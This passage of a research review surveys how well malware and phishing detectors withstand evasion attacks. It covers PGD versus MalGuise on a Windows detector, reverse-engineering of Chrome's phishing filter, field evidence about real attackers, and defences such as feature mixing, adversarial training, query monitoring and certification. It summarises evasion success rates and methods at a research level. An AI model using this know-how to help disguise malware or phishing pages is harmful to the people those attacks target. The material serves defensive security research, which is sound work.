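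These figures are only indirect evidence about gray-box attacks, because the attacker doesn't know whether his features match the target's. A gray-box attacker would know, and could discard edits that don't change any feature the target measures. Measuring the value of that knowledge would require comparing two attackers with the same malware, edits, data and number of queries, only one of whom has the target's feature list. The study doesn't make this comparison. It also never gives the attacker a known share of the features, so its results can't be compared with Apruzzese and Subrahmanian's scale.

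### Whether robustness carries over between families

If two attack families exploit the same weakness, training a detector against one should also protect it against the other. Li, Akil and Bertino tested this in April 2026 on the Windows detector that adapts to new malware each month. The detector converts each program into an image and classifies it with a neural network.

One attack family, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses full knowledge of the model to change every pixel by at most 2 or 8 steps on a 255-step scale, but does not ensure that the program still works. The other, MalGuise, alters the program itself, uses only the detector's score, and may increase the file's size by at most 5%. The researchers trained six versions of the detector against PGD and two against MalGuise. They measured success on the malware that all nine versions, including the undefended one, had flagged.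 The table gives averages over five months and three false-positive rates, and includes the most resistant PGD-trained version at each training strength.

| Version of the detector | Success of stronger PGD | Success of MalGuise | Recall without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Trained on weaker PGD | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Trained on stronger PGD | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
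| Trained on MalGuise, recent malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Trained on MalGuise, recent and older malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Robustness to one family did not carry over to the other. Both versions trained on MalGuise still missed every file that PGD altered. Training on PGD had no consistent effect on MalGuise's success rate. The largest drop, from 12.9% to 10.2%, is small compared with the month-to month variation, which had a standard deviation of 8.8 points for the undefended detector. Robustness did not fully carry over even within the PGD family. Training on weaker PGD cut that attack's success rate from 100% to 3.2%, but stronger PGD still succeeded on about three quarters of the files.

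Even the weaker PGD attack defeated the undefended detector every time, so the experiment could not detect a small benefit from training on MalGuise. Testing still smaller changes would show whether there is one. The results do rule out a benefit large enough to matter at either tested strength.

PGD changed feature values while MalGuise altered real files, but PGD also had full knowledge of the model and could change the whole image, while MalGuise had only the model's scores and a tight limit on file size. The experiment does not separate these advantages, so the gap between 100% and 12.9% for the undefended detector does not measure how much harder it is to alter real files than feature values.

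MalGuise succeeds least often against the version trained on recent and older malware, but that version flags less than a third of malware before any attack. If the success rates applied to all the malware each version detects, recall under MalGuise would be about 0.30 for this version, 0.61 for the undefended detector and 0.66 for the version trained only on recent malware. The version trained on recent and older malware also took the longest to prepare, at 18.4 hours for each monthly update compared with 0.76 hours for the version trained only on recent malware.

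### What a fair comparison must hold fixed and report

A fair comparison tests both attacks against the same trained detector and threshold, with the same malware and definition of success. The attackers should have the same knowledge, permitted edits, type of feedback and number of queries, except for the one difference under study. McFadden and colleagues come close to this standard, but they calculate success from feature vectors and assume the edited apps work.

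That assumption may favour some attacks over others. *DroidBreaker*, a study of attacks on Android detectors, finds that most existing problem-space attacks are impractical. Many of them insert whole modules from benign apps, which adds side-effect features and often makes the altered app fail to build. Attacks that insert only a few components are less effective. Suppose one attack evades the detector with 80% of its vectors but only 60% of the corresponding apps work, while a second evades it with 55% of its vectors and 95% of the corresponding apps work. The share of malware that both evades and works is 48% for the first attack and about 52% for the second. Researchers should therefore count broken files as failures and report how many there were.

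Computing effort also has to be equal. In *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026), one version of an attack succeeded 19.91% of the time after 10 steps of optimisation and 92.99% after 50, with the same limit on the size of the change. For another version, the same increase in steps raised the rate only from 2.84% to 3.51%. A comparison at 10 steps would have missed most of the difference between them. Researchers can avoid this problem by running each attack until more steps no longer help, provided they also report how long it took.

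The results should also include an attack's side effects. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* measures how much each generator enlarges its files and divides the fall in the EMBER score by that growth, because evasion rate alone is a poor measure of a generator. The ratio is useful when file size matters to the attacker, but a large fall in score does not help the attacker if the file stays above the detection threshold. Plotting recall under attack against file growth would show both evasion and the increase in file size.

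A complete report would give recall before and under attack at a stated false-positive rate, over a range of attack strengths. It would also include the results of random edits under the same limits and the variation between repeated runs. For a gray-box attack, it would state which features the attacker knows, which of those they can change, and whether they ever see the detector's output.

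## Evidence from deployed detectors and real attackers

Unlike the fixed detectors that researchers attack in the laboratory, a deployed detector may change from one week to the next, work alongside other defences, and run partly on servers that outsiders cannot inspect. The most closely studied example is the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser.

### Chrome's phishing filter in 2020

Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, studied a version of the filter that ran on each user's computer, an arrangement that makes features hard to keep secret. The filter applied logistic regression to 2,130 rules, which drew on 995 features of a page's address, code and text. The browser stored these features in disguised form, but the researchers recovered 878 of them (88%) and worked out 1,952 of the rules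 (92%). An earlier team had recovered 801 features.

Before any attack, the filter flagged only 305 of 3,000 phishing sites, a recall of about 10%. Lei and colleagues altered those 305 sites in three settings: with almost full knowledge of the filter, with knowledge of the rules but not the weights (their gray-box case), and with knowledge of neither. All 305 evaded the filter in every setting, and screenshots of the altered pages were identical to those of the originals. The impact was therefore 1, the highest possible value, although recall fell by only about ten percentage points because it was so low before the attack.

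The gray-box and black-box attackers could also see the filter's score for each attempt, and the success rate was 100% throughout. The experiment therefore cannot show how much knowing the rules helped.

Lei and colleagues then tested altered pages on a second product, Bitdefender's TrafficLight, without knowing how it worked. It had caught only 32 of the 305 original pages. Of those 32, none evaded it when altered with full knowledge of Google's filter, but 16 did after the gray-box attack and 26 after the black-box attack. The researchers attribute the full-knowledge attack's failure to its making small changes specific to Google's filter. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the black-box evasion rate of 81% runs from about 65% to 91%.

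Lei and colleagues proposed Pelican as a mitigation. The program compares the structure of each new page with recently detected phishing pages and flags close matches. Pelican caught all 915 altered pages, but each was a copy of a page the filter had already detected. They acknowledge that Pelican is weak if the phisher never exposes an original page that the filter can detect. This is a serious limit because the filter misses nine phishing sites in ten, so most originals would never enter Pelican's records.

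### How the filter has changed

*Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, 2024) followed Chrome's phishing filter from 2019 to 2023. During that time, Google added a second classifier that examines a page's appearance and began setting the detection thresholds from its servers. When either classifier flags a page, Chrome reports it to Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites. Safe Browsing can then add the address to a blocklist that also protects Firefox and Safari users.

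The older classifier still detected few phishing sites. Pourmohamad and colleagues put its detection rate at 14%, but they attribute that figure to both a May 2020 test and the newest model they tested. Elsewhere they give a miss rate of 96% for May 2020. The browser did not run the classifier on 34% of the 300 phishing sites in that month's test, so those misses don't show how well the classifier resists altered features.

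The same researchers tested whether detection in one person's browser led Google to protect everyone else. In May 2020 they put 490 harmless imitations of phishing sites online. Google's blocklist included 310 of the 315 sites they reported directly, but only one of the 175 they left for the browser to find. After they informed Google in February 2021, the company agreed with the findings and said it was working on improvements. The same problems were still present in a test that July.

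By April 2023, the blocklist covered 10% of unreported sites within an hour and 51% within seven days. These figures exclude sites that used cloaking, which shows harmless content to security scanners and the phishing page to victims. Most cloaked sites remained unblocked. *PhishTime* tested browser blocklists with 2,862 harmless sites over nine months and found a class of evasion that the blocklists could not detect. Unlike the attacks in most feature-based experiments, cloaking can prevent a scanner from measuring the phishing page.

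In 2023, Miao, Feng and colleagues tested the new appearance classifier in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles*. They collected 135 real phishing pages that it flagged and altered them with full knowledge of the model, and all 135 evaded it. They also report that the evasion method from the earlier team that recovered 801 features still worked against the older classifier. Adding a second classifier had made evasion more work for attackers, but neither classifier withstood an attack designed for it.

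Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025) later announced in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* that Chrome would run a language model on the user's computer when a page showed signs of a technical-support scam. The model extracts signals such as the page's apparent purpose, and Safe Browsing combines them with other information to reach a verdict. At first, Chrome sent these signals to Google only for users who had chosen the stronger Enhanced Protection setting.

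Rijo (2026) reports in *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users* that in October 2026 Google introduced a separate warning for sites it suspects with less confidence and moved the language-model checks to its servers. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers* that Chrome can now send Safe Browsing the pages that Enhanced Protection users visit. An attacker who examines their own copy of the browser therefore sees less of the system than Lei and colleagues did. The success rates from 2020 and 2023 apply to single components, not to the current combination.

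### What real attackers appear to do

All these evasion tests used software written by researchers to find changes that worked. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that practical attackers use simpler and cheaper methods. The title refers to attacks that calculate how each feature affects a model's error. Some of the six authors worked at Meta, Norton and the security company Robust Intelligence. The group wrote the paper after people from industry said at a 2022 research seminar that "real attackers guess".

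Apruzzese and colleagues first searched a public database of AI incidents and found none caused by such calculations. They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector used deep learning. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts had to review. The vast majority simply differed from anything in the training data. The researchers examined 100 of the evasive pages and found simple tactics that phishers had used for decades.

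This is good evidence that simple tactics can trouble a commercial detector, but weaker evidence that sophisticated tactics are rare, because the 9,000 pages had scores close to the detection threshold. The sample therefore excludes any attack that made the detector confident a page was legitimate. A later paper co-written by the same lead researcher calls the 9,000 pages false negatives, meaning confirmed misses, but the original presentation describes them only as uncertain cases.

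The second case study describes Facebook's four-layer spam detection system. The upper layers stop attacks at scale, including attempts to learn about the system by submitting many inputs. Few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. All the layers combine machine learning with other methods. The system also delays its response, so an attacker may not know which action led to a block, or even that a classifier was involved. Evading the deployed system therefore takes more than defeating one model in a laboratory.

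For the third case study, Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winner's attack took less effort if measured by queries, but someone who needed a working page quickly might prefer the other. The contestants were not criminals, so the contest shows what expertise can achieve but not how often phishers use it.

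Researchers seldom count this kind of effort. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included human effort. The costs that Allagan and colleagues assigned to phishing changes also exclude the time an attacker needs to learn which changes work.

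The follow-up to *SpacePhish* found that one easy change to a page could defeat some detectors. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* points out that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the best ones, much as a gradient-based search does. Such an attacker would still be running a systematic search.

Apruzzese and colleagues are careful about their main claim. In their presentation, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detectors, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients, but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others rather than adding an independent observation.

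### Whether people notice altered pages

A phishing page has to deceive a person as well as a detector. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) asked 470 people in the United States to rate screenshots of 15 pages each, seven of them legitimate. Half the participants saw ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw phishing pages that had evaded a detector, some altered by the researchers and some collected from the web.

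| Type of phishing page | Share of ratings that recognised it as phishing |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% |
| Altered by researchers, with visible errors in the text | 85% |
| Altered by researchers, three other ways | 50% to 56% |
| Real pages that had evaded a commercial detector | 63% |

Errors in the text made pages much easier to recognise as phishing. Yuan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in recognition between unaltered pages and the other three types of laboratory page, although this does not prove that all these pages are equally deceptive. When participants recognised one of these three types, few mentioned the alteration, and most gave unrelated reasons, such as an unusual login request.

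The real evasive pages were significantly easier to recognise than the unaltered ones, but evasion may not be the cause. The evasive pages were not made from the unaltered ones, and they imitated only eight of the 15 brands. The phishers who made them may also have built less convincing pages. Even so, participants failed to recognise them in 37% of ratings. A page like that can be more useful to a phisher than one that would deceive 49% of viewers if the browser didn't block it.

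Yuan and colleagues had told participants that the study was about phishing, so these recognition rates are probably higher than they would be in daily life. Participants did slightly worse on pages that imitated brands whose sites they said they visited often, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

Miao and colleagues asked 23 computer science students to find the altered parts of pages designed to evade Chrome's appearance classifier. The students correctly located an alteration in 34% of the altered pages and wrongly reported one in 33% of the originals, so the alterations were evidently hard to see. But because the students were looking for visual faults, the result does not show how many would have entered a password.

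### What field evidence misses

Successful evasions are the hardest to count because a detector does not record the attacks it misses. Researchers often depend on the people targeted to report them. For *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues collected ten months of phishing messages reported by employees of five companies. Every message had passed all the companies' security layers, which confirms that evasion occurs in practice. But the collection contains only messages that somebody noticed, so the most convincing ones are the least likely to be included.

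Reports also favour large campaigns. Suppose each recipient has an independent probability q of noticing a message and reporting it. The probability that a campaign sent to n people produces at least one report is then:

probability of discovery = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each recipient independently has a 5% chance of reporting a phishing message, a campaign sent to 100 people has a 99.4% chance of being reported at least once, compared with 40% for one sent to ten people and 5% for a message sent to one person. A phisher who studies one company's defences and attacks a few of its employees could therefore be nearly absent from the data, even if such attacks often succeed.

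Investigators also miss cases because malicious sites may disappear before anyone examines them, or may use cloaking to show investigators something harmless. Bawa and colleagues found that the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes.

Companies publish few figures that would fill these gaps, and those can be hard to interpret. Google says that Enhanced Protection makes users ten times safer from phishing and scams than the standard setting. mobiFlip's *Google Chrome verbessert Schutz vor Phishing und Online-Betrug* (2026) points out that this figure compares the average number of warnings shown, not attacks prevented. More warnings could mean more detected phishing, more false alarms, or riskier browsing by people who choose that setting. The figure doesn't measure the filter's recall or its impact under attack.

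A product can fail to flag something for reasons other than a classifier error. In *An Evasion Attack against ML-based Phishing URL Detectors*, Sabir, Babar and Gaire (2020) generated deceptive web addresses that evaded 41 reproduced detectors at average rates of 66% for famous brands and 85% for less popular ones. They also report that Google Safe Browsing and VirusTotal did not detect these addresses. But the addresses were still available for registration, so neither service had a phishing page to find. The result shows that the services did not block the addresses in advance, but not that they would have missed a live attack.

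Even a confirmed evasion does not show what the attacker knew about the detector. The attacker might have studied a list of its features, tested versions until one passed, bought a ready-made page, or changed the page for reasons unrelated to detection. Yuan and colleagues say they cannot be sure which changes phishers made to the real pages in their study, because they have no originals to compare them with. Investigators would need earlier versions of a page or records of the attacker's tests to tell whether the attacker used gray-box knowledge or got lucky.

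The same problem applies to variants made with AI, because a finished page doesn't necessarily show whether a person or a language model wrote it. The commercial detector's 9,000 uncertain pages date from July 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so they cannot show how often phishers now generate variants this way. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the view that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many varied examples with no obvious feature in common. AI has probably made such tools cheaper to build, so a sample from 2022 is a poor guide to what attackers can do now.

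## Tests of defences

Investigators rarely learn what a successful attacker knew, so researchers judge defences mainly by simulated attacks. The results depend heavily on whether the attacker responds to the defence. A static test repeats the changes that worked against the undefended detector. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows about the defence and searches for changes that defeat the defended detector. McFadden and colleagues hardened Android detectors by training them on evasive malware and tested them both ways. Fixed attack policies succeeded on 0.1% of malware over three years. When the attacker could learn from the hardened detectors directly, the rate was 9.9% over two years. The difference in periods is unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap.

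### The Protective Operation Chain

Apruzzese and Subrahmanian designed the Protective Operation Chain (POC), a defence for phishing detectors that mixes the features before the classifier receives them. A chain takes one or more original features, applies simple functions such as a logarithm, a sine or a power, and combines the results by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The defender draws the chains at random and trains the classifier only on their values. In the main experiments, 20 chains replaced between 27 and 48 features, and every original feature appeared in at least one chain. For each classifier, they tried 100 sets of chains and kept the set that performed best without an attack.

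They explain the idea with a page that has two yes-or-no features, f₁ and f₂, both equal to 1, and a chain that adds them. The last column of the table is not in their example.

| Page | f₁ | f₂ | f₁ + f₂ | f₁ × f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After a change to f₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After a change to both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When an attacker changes f₁ from 1 to 0, an ordinary detector receives the full change, but the sum f₁ + f₂ falls only from 2 to 1. The attacker must also change f₂ to bring the sum to 0. The altered page therefore stays closer to the original, which may help the classifier recognise it. But a decision tree that splits at 1.5 treats sums of 1 and 0 alike, so one change is enough to defeat that test. Multiplication is worse for the defender because changing either feature brings the product to 0. Random mixing can therefore reduce the effect of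 changing one feature or give the attacker more ways to alter the classifier's input.

### Where it helped and where it failed

The next table gives the average fall in impact across the 13 classifiers. A negative number means the attack did more damage with the defence than without it.

| Attack | LNU-Phish | DeltaPhish | Mendeley | UCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter address | 0.103 | 0.166 | 0.344 | 0.055 |
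| Added links | 0.112 | −0.220 | 0.241 | 0.156 |
| Both | 0.046 | 0.224 | 0.378 | 0.535 |
| Random changes to 10–70% of features | 0.021 to 0.053 | 0.012 to 0.138 | 0.039 to 0.106 | −0.005 to 0.124 |

The largest gain was on UCI, where the impact of the combined attack fell from 0.97 to about 0.44, but the researchers may have confused phishing with legitimate sites on that dataset. On DeltaPhish, the impact of the added links doubled from 0.214 to 0.434, and nine of the 13 classifiers became more vulnerable to them. For k-nearest neighbours, the impact rose from 0.081 to 0.957.

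Gains against random changes were much smaller. On UCI they were close to zero until the attacker changed 70% of the features, and a single decision tree accounted for about half of the gain at that level. Some detectors did far worse with POC. On LNU-Phish, POC raised the impact on the random forest from 0.137 to 0.545 when the attacker changed 70% of the features.

The table shows recall without POC and then with it for the best classifier on each dataset, which is the one a defender would care about most. The recall figures under attack come from the published impacts.

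| Dataset and classifier | No attack | Added links | Both fixed changes | 70% of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LNU-Phish, gradient boosting | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.83 → 0.82 | 0.81 → 0.83 | 0.47 → 0.66 |
| DeltaPhish, gradient boosting | 0.990 → 0.975 | 0.93 → 0.53 | 0.00 → 0.07 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Mendeley, extra trees | 0.988 → 0.954 | 0.91 → 0.82 | 0.37 → 0.63 | 0.21 → 0.34 |
| UCI, extra trees | 0.992 → 0.994 | 0.90 → 0.94 | 0.00 → 0.45 | 0.91 → 0.77 |

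Apruzzese and Subrahmanian recommend POC for the best classifier on every dataset except DeltaPhish. They suggest POC suits DeltaPhish poorly because that dataset covers only phishing on compromised sites.

A defence can reduce the impact of an attack and still leave the detector catching less phishing. With logistic regression on LNU-Phish, POC reduced the impact of the shorter address by 0.028, so it counts as a success in the published results. But POC also lowered recall before the attack from 0.977 to 0.904. Under attack, the defended version caught about 93% of phishing pages and the ordinary one about 97%.

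### The cost in false alarms

Apruzzese and Subrahmanian's high p-values for recall and F1 (0.37 and 0.23) do not prove that POC leaves ordinary performance unchanged, and neither test measured false positives separately. In the published results, the false-positive rate rose for 34 of the 52 detectors, fell for 10 and stayed the same for 8. If rises and falls were equally likely, the probability of a split this uneven would be below 0.001, but this calculation assumes that the detectors are independent, which they are not.

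Most of the harm was on Mendeley, where the average false-positive rate rose from 4.2% to 16.1%. The recall of k-nearest neighbours barely changed there, from 0.984 to 0.983, but its false-positive rate rose from 3.7% to 12.4%. Even for extra trees, the best classifier, the rate rose from 0.6% to 2.9%. The defence loses some information, although the researchers argue that the defended and ordinary detectors use the same information because every feature appears in some chain. A sum of 1 does not show which of two features is present, and on Mendeley the defence reduces 48 features to 20 numbers.

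They also tested versions of POC that omit some features, using gradient boosting on LNU-Phish. With 70% of the features (19 of 27), recall stayed at 83% or more under all ten attacks, and the three fixed attacks had no effect. An attacker gains nothing by changing a feature that the detector does not use. However, the false-positive rate was 7.3%, compared with 0.1% for the ordinary detector, which means about 230 false alarms instead of three on the roughly 3,150 legitimate pages in the test set.

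The comparison also favours the defence, because the two detectors have different false-positive rates. Lowering the ordinary detector's threshold until it also flagged 7.3% of legitimate pages would raise its recall under attack, perhaps by a lot. Without that test, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from POC and how much from simply flagging more pages.

### Protection that depends on secrecy

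The simulated phishers attacked the defended detectors with the same kinds of changes as before, without knowing about the chains or adapting to them, so these were static tests. Apruzzese and Subrahmanian argue that POC makes a detector hard to reverse-engineer, partly because it uses functions that are hard to invert, but they did not have anyone try to reverse-engineer one.

Those functions hide less than they seem to. A yes-or-no feature has only two values, and unless a function merges them, a decision tree can separate the new values as easily as the old ones. More importantly, a phisher needs only one page that gets through, so he does not have to reconstruct the chains. If he can test pages, he may find one by trial, as REPLICANT usually did with Android apps even when its surrogate used the wrong features. The features he can change easily still feed into the chains, so mixing them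 does not necessarily make the easiest evasion harder.

A defender can draw new chains whenever they retrain the detector, which would make stolen knowledge outdated. Apruzzese and Subrahmanian drew 1,000 random sets of chains for gradient boosting on LNU-Phish, without selecting the best. Leaving aside outliers, recall stayed above 98% and the false-positive rate below 1%, so frequent replacement looks feasible for that detector. To show that it stops an informed attacker, researchers would need to give the attacker either the current chains or feedback from the detector, then measure recall again.

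### Training on altered malware

In adversarial training, the defender alters malicious samples as an attacker would, labels them malicious and adds them to the training data. This defence does not rely on keeping the features secret. Montaruli and colleagues used it on their XGBoost detector of malicious Python packages, adding only the 20% of altered packages that the original model scored as most malicious. They then reran the attack on the retrained model, so the attacker could adapt to its scores. They measured recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

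| Detector | Recall, original packages | Recall, altered packages | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary XGBoost | 95.27% | 24.30% | 74% |
| Retrained XGBoost | 95.64% | 86.81% | 9% |

This is a large improvement against an attacker with feedback, but the attacker used the same set of code rewrites as the defender. Rullo similarly criticises earlier research on adversarial training for often using one attack method to produce both training and test samples.

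Results on new packages were more modest. Montaruli and colleagues collected 122,398 releases from PyPI over 80 days, 354 of them malicious. With about 1,210 false alarms each, the retrained detector found 246 malicious packages and the ordinary one found 242. The retrained detector found six more of the packages with disguised code and two fewer of the others. The researchers had chosen the 20% share of altered packages by comparing ten shares on this same collection, so the gain of four could easily be a product of that choice. Detectors retrained with the other nine shares all found fewer malicious packages than the ordinary one, and the one retrained with all the altered packages found only 146.

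A later 37-day collection provides better evidence, because the researchers had already chosen the share. The retrained detector found 153 of 216 malicious packages and the ordinary one found 147. When both also trained on the first collection, they found 180 and 167. Adversarial training therefore seems not to have harmed ordinary detection here, and may have improved it. At the 0.1% false-positive rate that Montaruli and colleagues propose for PyPI, their final detector found 92 of the 216 and raised 81 false alarms. The 86.81% recall under attack does not apply at that stricter threshold.

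### When the attacker learns new changes

McFadden and colleagues tested adversarial training against a wider range of attackers. They trained seven Android classifiers for 15 rounds, each time adding evasive malware to the training data from an attack with full access to the classifier. They trained one set of classifiers on malware altered by REPLICANT and another on malware altered by APG. They then ran both attacks against both sets, again with full access.

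| Training data | Success of REPLICANT | Success of APG | F1 in the first month, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | Not in this comparison | Not in this comparison | 80.4% |
| With malware altered by APG | 62.4% | 35.6% | 77.3% |
| With malware altered by REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% | 74.8% |

Every classifier had originally detected all the malware in these tests, so the better-defended set's recall on it was about 90% under REPLICANT and 84% under APG. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sets to variety in the altered malware. APG always picks the change that looks best at the time, so it keeps returning to a small group of changes, while REPLICANT tries different changes as it learns and produces many versions of each app. These recall figures are averages, and one of the classifiers trained on REPLICANT's malware still missed 51.2% of the apps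 altered by APG.

Without an attack, F1 in the first month was 5.6 points lower with the defence, and nearly 18 points lower for the support vector machine with evenly spread weights. F1 does not show how much of the drop came from false alarms. Averaged over three years, F1 was slightly higher with the defence, at 29.5% compared with 26.7%, possibly because the altered samples resembled some later malware.

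The most important test gave the attacker changes that the defender had not trained on. McFadden and colleagues first limited both sides to half of the available code fragments, and REPLICANT succeeded on 8.7% of the malware. When they gave the attacker the full collection, it succeeded on 91.3%. The classifiers had learned to resist particular changes, which gave them little protection against others. Li, Akil and Bertino found a similar result in their Windows experiments, where training against one attack family did not protect against another.

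These results are from feature vectors, and the new fragments came from the same kind of source as the old ones. A real attacker might find useful new changes more slowly. But the defender cannot list every change that attackers will discover, so adversarial training has to continue as long as the detector is in use.

### Watching for suspicious queries

Other defences try to detect the attacker's search for an evasive file rather than the file itself. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) presented the first such defence for malware detection. Earlier defences, designed mostly for images, looked for queries that were unusually similar to each other or unlike the training data. Some tracked each account separately, so an attacker could get around this by using several accounts.

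MalProtect sits between users and the classifier and keeps a rolling record of recent queries from all accounts. Several indicators each give this record a score from 0 to 1, for example by measuring the distance between queries, the features they share and how well they fit a model of normal queries. A second model combines the scores to detect whether an attack is under way. If it detects no attack, the query goes to the classifier.

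Rashid and Such tested the defence MalProtect against attackers who altered Android and Windows feature vectors. The gray-box attacker had the classifier's training data and knew its features but not its learned parameters. The black-box attacker had only the classifier's outputs and a general idea of the kind of features it used. Neither attacker knew about MalProtect, which reduced the evasion rate by more than 80% across these settings. An adaptive attacker with complete knowledge of the system also failed to achieve significant evasion. Including this attacker makes the test stronger than the one for POC.

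A relative reduction in evasion is different from recall. If 90% of altered files evaded the detector before, an 80% reduction would still leave 18% undetected. The figure also does not measure how the defence affects legitimate users, whose queries can also form unusual patterns. For example, a developer who scans successive builds of a program sends a series of similar files, much as an attacker does.

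Query monitoring also works only where the defender receives the queries. An attacker who has a copy of the detector on his own computer, as Chrome users did in 2020, can test files without the defender seeing. An attacker who prepares a file on a surrogate may submit it to the real detector only once. Rashid and Such report some protection against such transfer attacks, but they designed their system for repeated queries. Query monitoring makes most sense when the detector runs on a company's servers and uses a robust classifier.

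### What a certificate covers

None of these tests rules out a better attack. A certificate is meant to do so for a single input, by proving that no change within a stated limit can alter its label. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to the 2,381 EMBER features of Windows programs, using randomised smoothing.

Their detector makes 50 randomly disturbed copies of a file's feature vector. In each copy it sets a share of the feature groups to zero and adds random noise to some of the remaining features. A classifier trained on similar copies labels each one, and the majority decides. From the share of votes for the winning label, the researchers calculate a cautious lower bound, p. The certified radius is then:

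R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the size of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In the paper's example, 90 of 100 copies are labelled malicious, p is about 0.78, σ is 0.3 and R is about 0.23. Under the certificate, the label stays the same for every vector less than 0.23 away, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all features.

Even if this guarantee is valid, it covers only very small changes. With 50 copies and σ = 0.3, a unanimous vote gives a radius of at most about 0.3. If the features keep their original units, adding one imported function raises a count by 1 and adding one byte raises the file size by 1, so both changes are outside the radius. Rescaling the features would change these distances, but the protection would then depend on the scale. Giri and colleagues point out that most of their rewritten programs have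 vectors more than 99% similar to the originals, but they measured similarity by the angle between the vectors, which does not limit the distance. Two vectors of length 1,000 can be 99% similar by this measure and still be 141 units apart.

A certificate also concerns stability, not correctness. If the detector confidently labels a malicious file benign, that mistake can receive a certificate too.

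A more basic problem is that the formula comes from a result for classifiers that add independent noise to every feature. Giri and colleagues add noise to only some features, so the proof does not apply to their detector. A simple case shows that the guarantee can fail. Suppose a classifier flags any file whose value for one feature is below 0.5. The detector removes 20% of the groups and adds noise to 10% of the remaining features, as the paper describes. An attacker raises that feature from 0.49 to 0.51.

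| What happens to the feature in a copy | Share of copies | Label at 0.49 | Label at 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 20% | Malicious | Malicious |
| Left alone | 72% | Malicious | Benign |
| Noise added | 8% | Malicious in about half | Malicious in about half |
| Total malicious votes | | About 96% | About 24% |

At 0.49, about 48 of 50 copies are classified as malicious, and the formula gives a radius of roughly 0.2. But a change of only 0.02 reverses the majority, so the certificate is not valid for the detector as described. A version that added noise to every feature could provide a valid one.

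### What the smoothed detector withstood

Giri and colleagues tested whether the detector was still robust in practice, using a tool that rewrites Windows programs without changing what they do. The recall figures are for malware only.

| Change to the malware | Ordinary detector | Smoothed detector |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting alone | 99.80% | 99.86% |
| Rewriting, then noise in 10% of feature groups | 94.77% | 99.86% |
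| Rewriting, then noise in 40% of feature groups | 84.14% | 99.60% |

The rewriting had no visible effect on the ordinary detector, whose recall on unaltered malware was 99.77%. Losses appeared only after Giri and colleagues added noise to the extracted features, although they conclude that such rewriting significantly degrades ordinary detectors. The noise was random, did not correspond to working files and resembled the noise used to train the smoothed detector. No attacker searched for changes that would alter the outcome of the vote. The results therefore show that the smoothed detector tolerates damaged data, but not that it resists evasion.

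The published figures imply a false-positive rate of about 0.3% for both the smoothed and ordinary detectors, although the smoothed one has to classify 50 copies of every file. A second experiment used MalConv, which reads raw bytes. Smoothing lowered its recall on unaltered files from 99.26% to 97.11%. With 40% of the bytes corrupted, the ordinary version's recall rose to 100% because it labelled nearly everything malicious, whereas an evasion attack tries to get malicious files labelled benign.

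### Synthetic malware variants

Adversarial training requires enough malware to alter, which a defender may not have when a new campaign starts. In *Phantomware*, Rullo instead creates artificial examples inside the detector, MalConv, which reduces each file to 128 numbers before its last layer assigns a label. Phantomware creates the examples from these numbers, so nobody has to build or run new malware.

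The method starts from benign files that are close to the new malware family or at the edges of the benign collection. It calculates the direction that leads from these files to the family, giving more weight to the numbers that best separate the two. Each synthetic example is then:

synthetic example = benign file + α × direction

The value of α varies randomly between 0.1 and 1. Rullo labels the results malicious and retrains only the last layer on a mix of real files and synthetic examples. One real sample of the family is enough to calculate a direction.

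Rullo simulated new campaigns using 57 malware families, one at a time. For each family, the detector trained on five of its files and tens of thousands from the others, and was then tested on the family's ten newest files. Without Phantomware, the detector missed 10.5% of the test files, or about 60 of 570. All the misses were in 23 families, where recall was about 74%. Rullo's evaluation of Phantomware concentrates on these families, which makes gains easier to find because the other 34 already had perfect recall and could only get worse.

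Rullo reports that 50 synthetic examples per family improved detection of new variants and made the detector more robust to adversarially generated malware. The robustness test was adaptive only if the attack targeted the retrained detector rather than the original.

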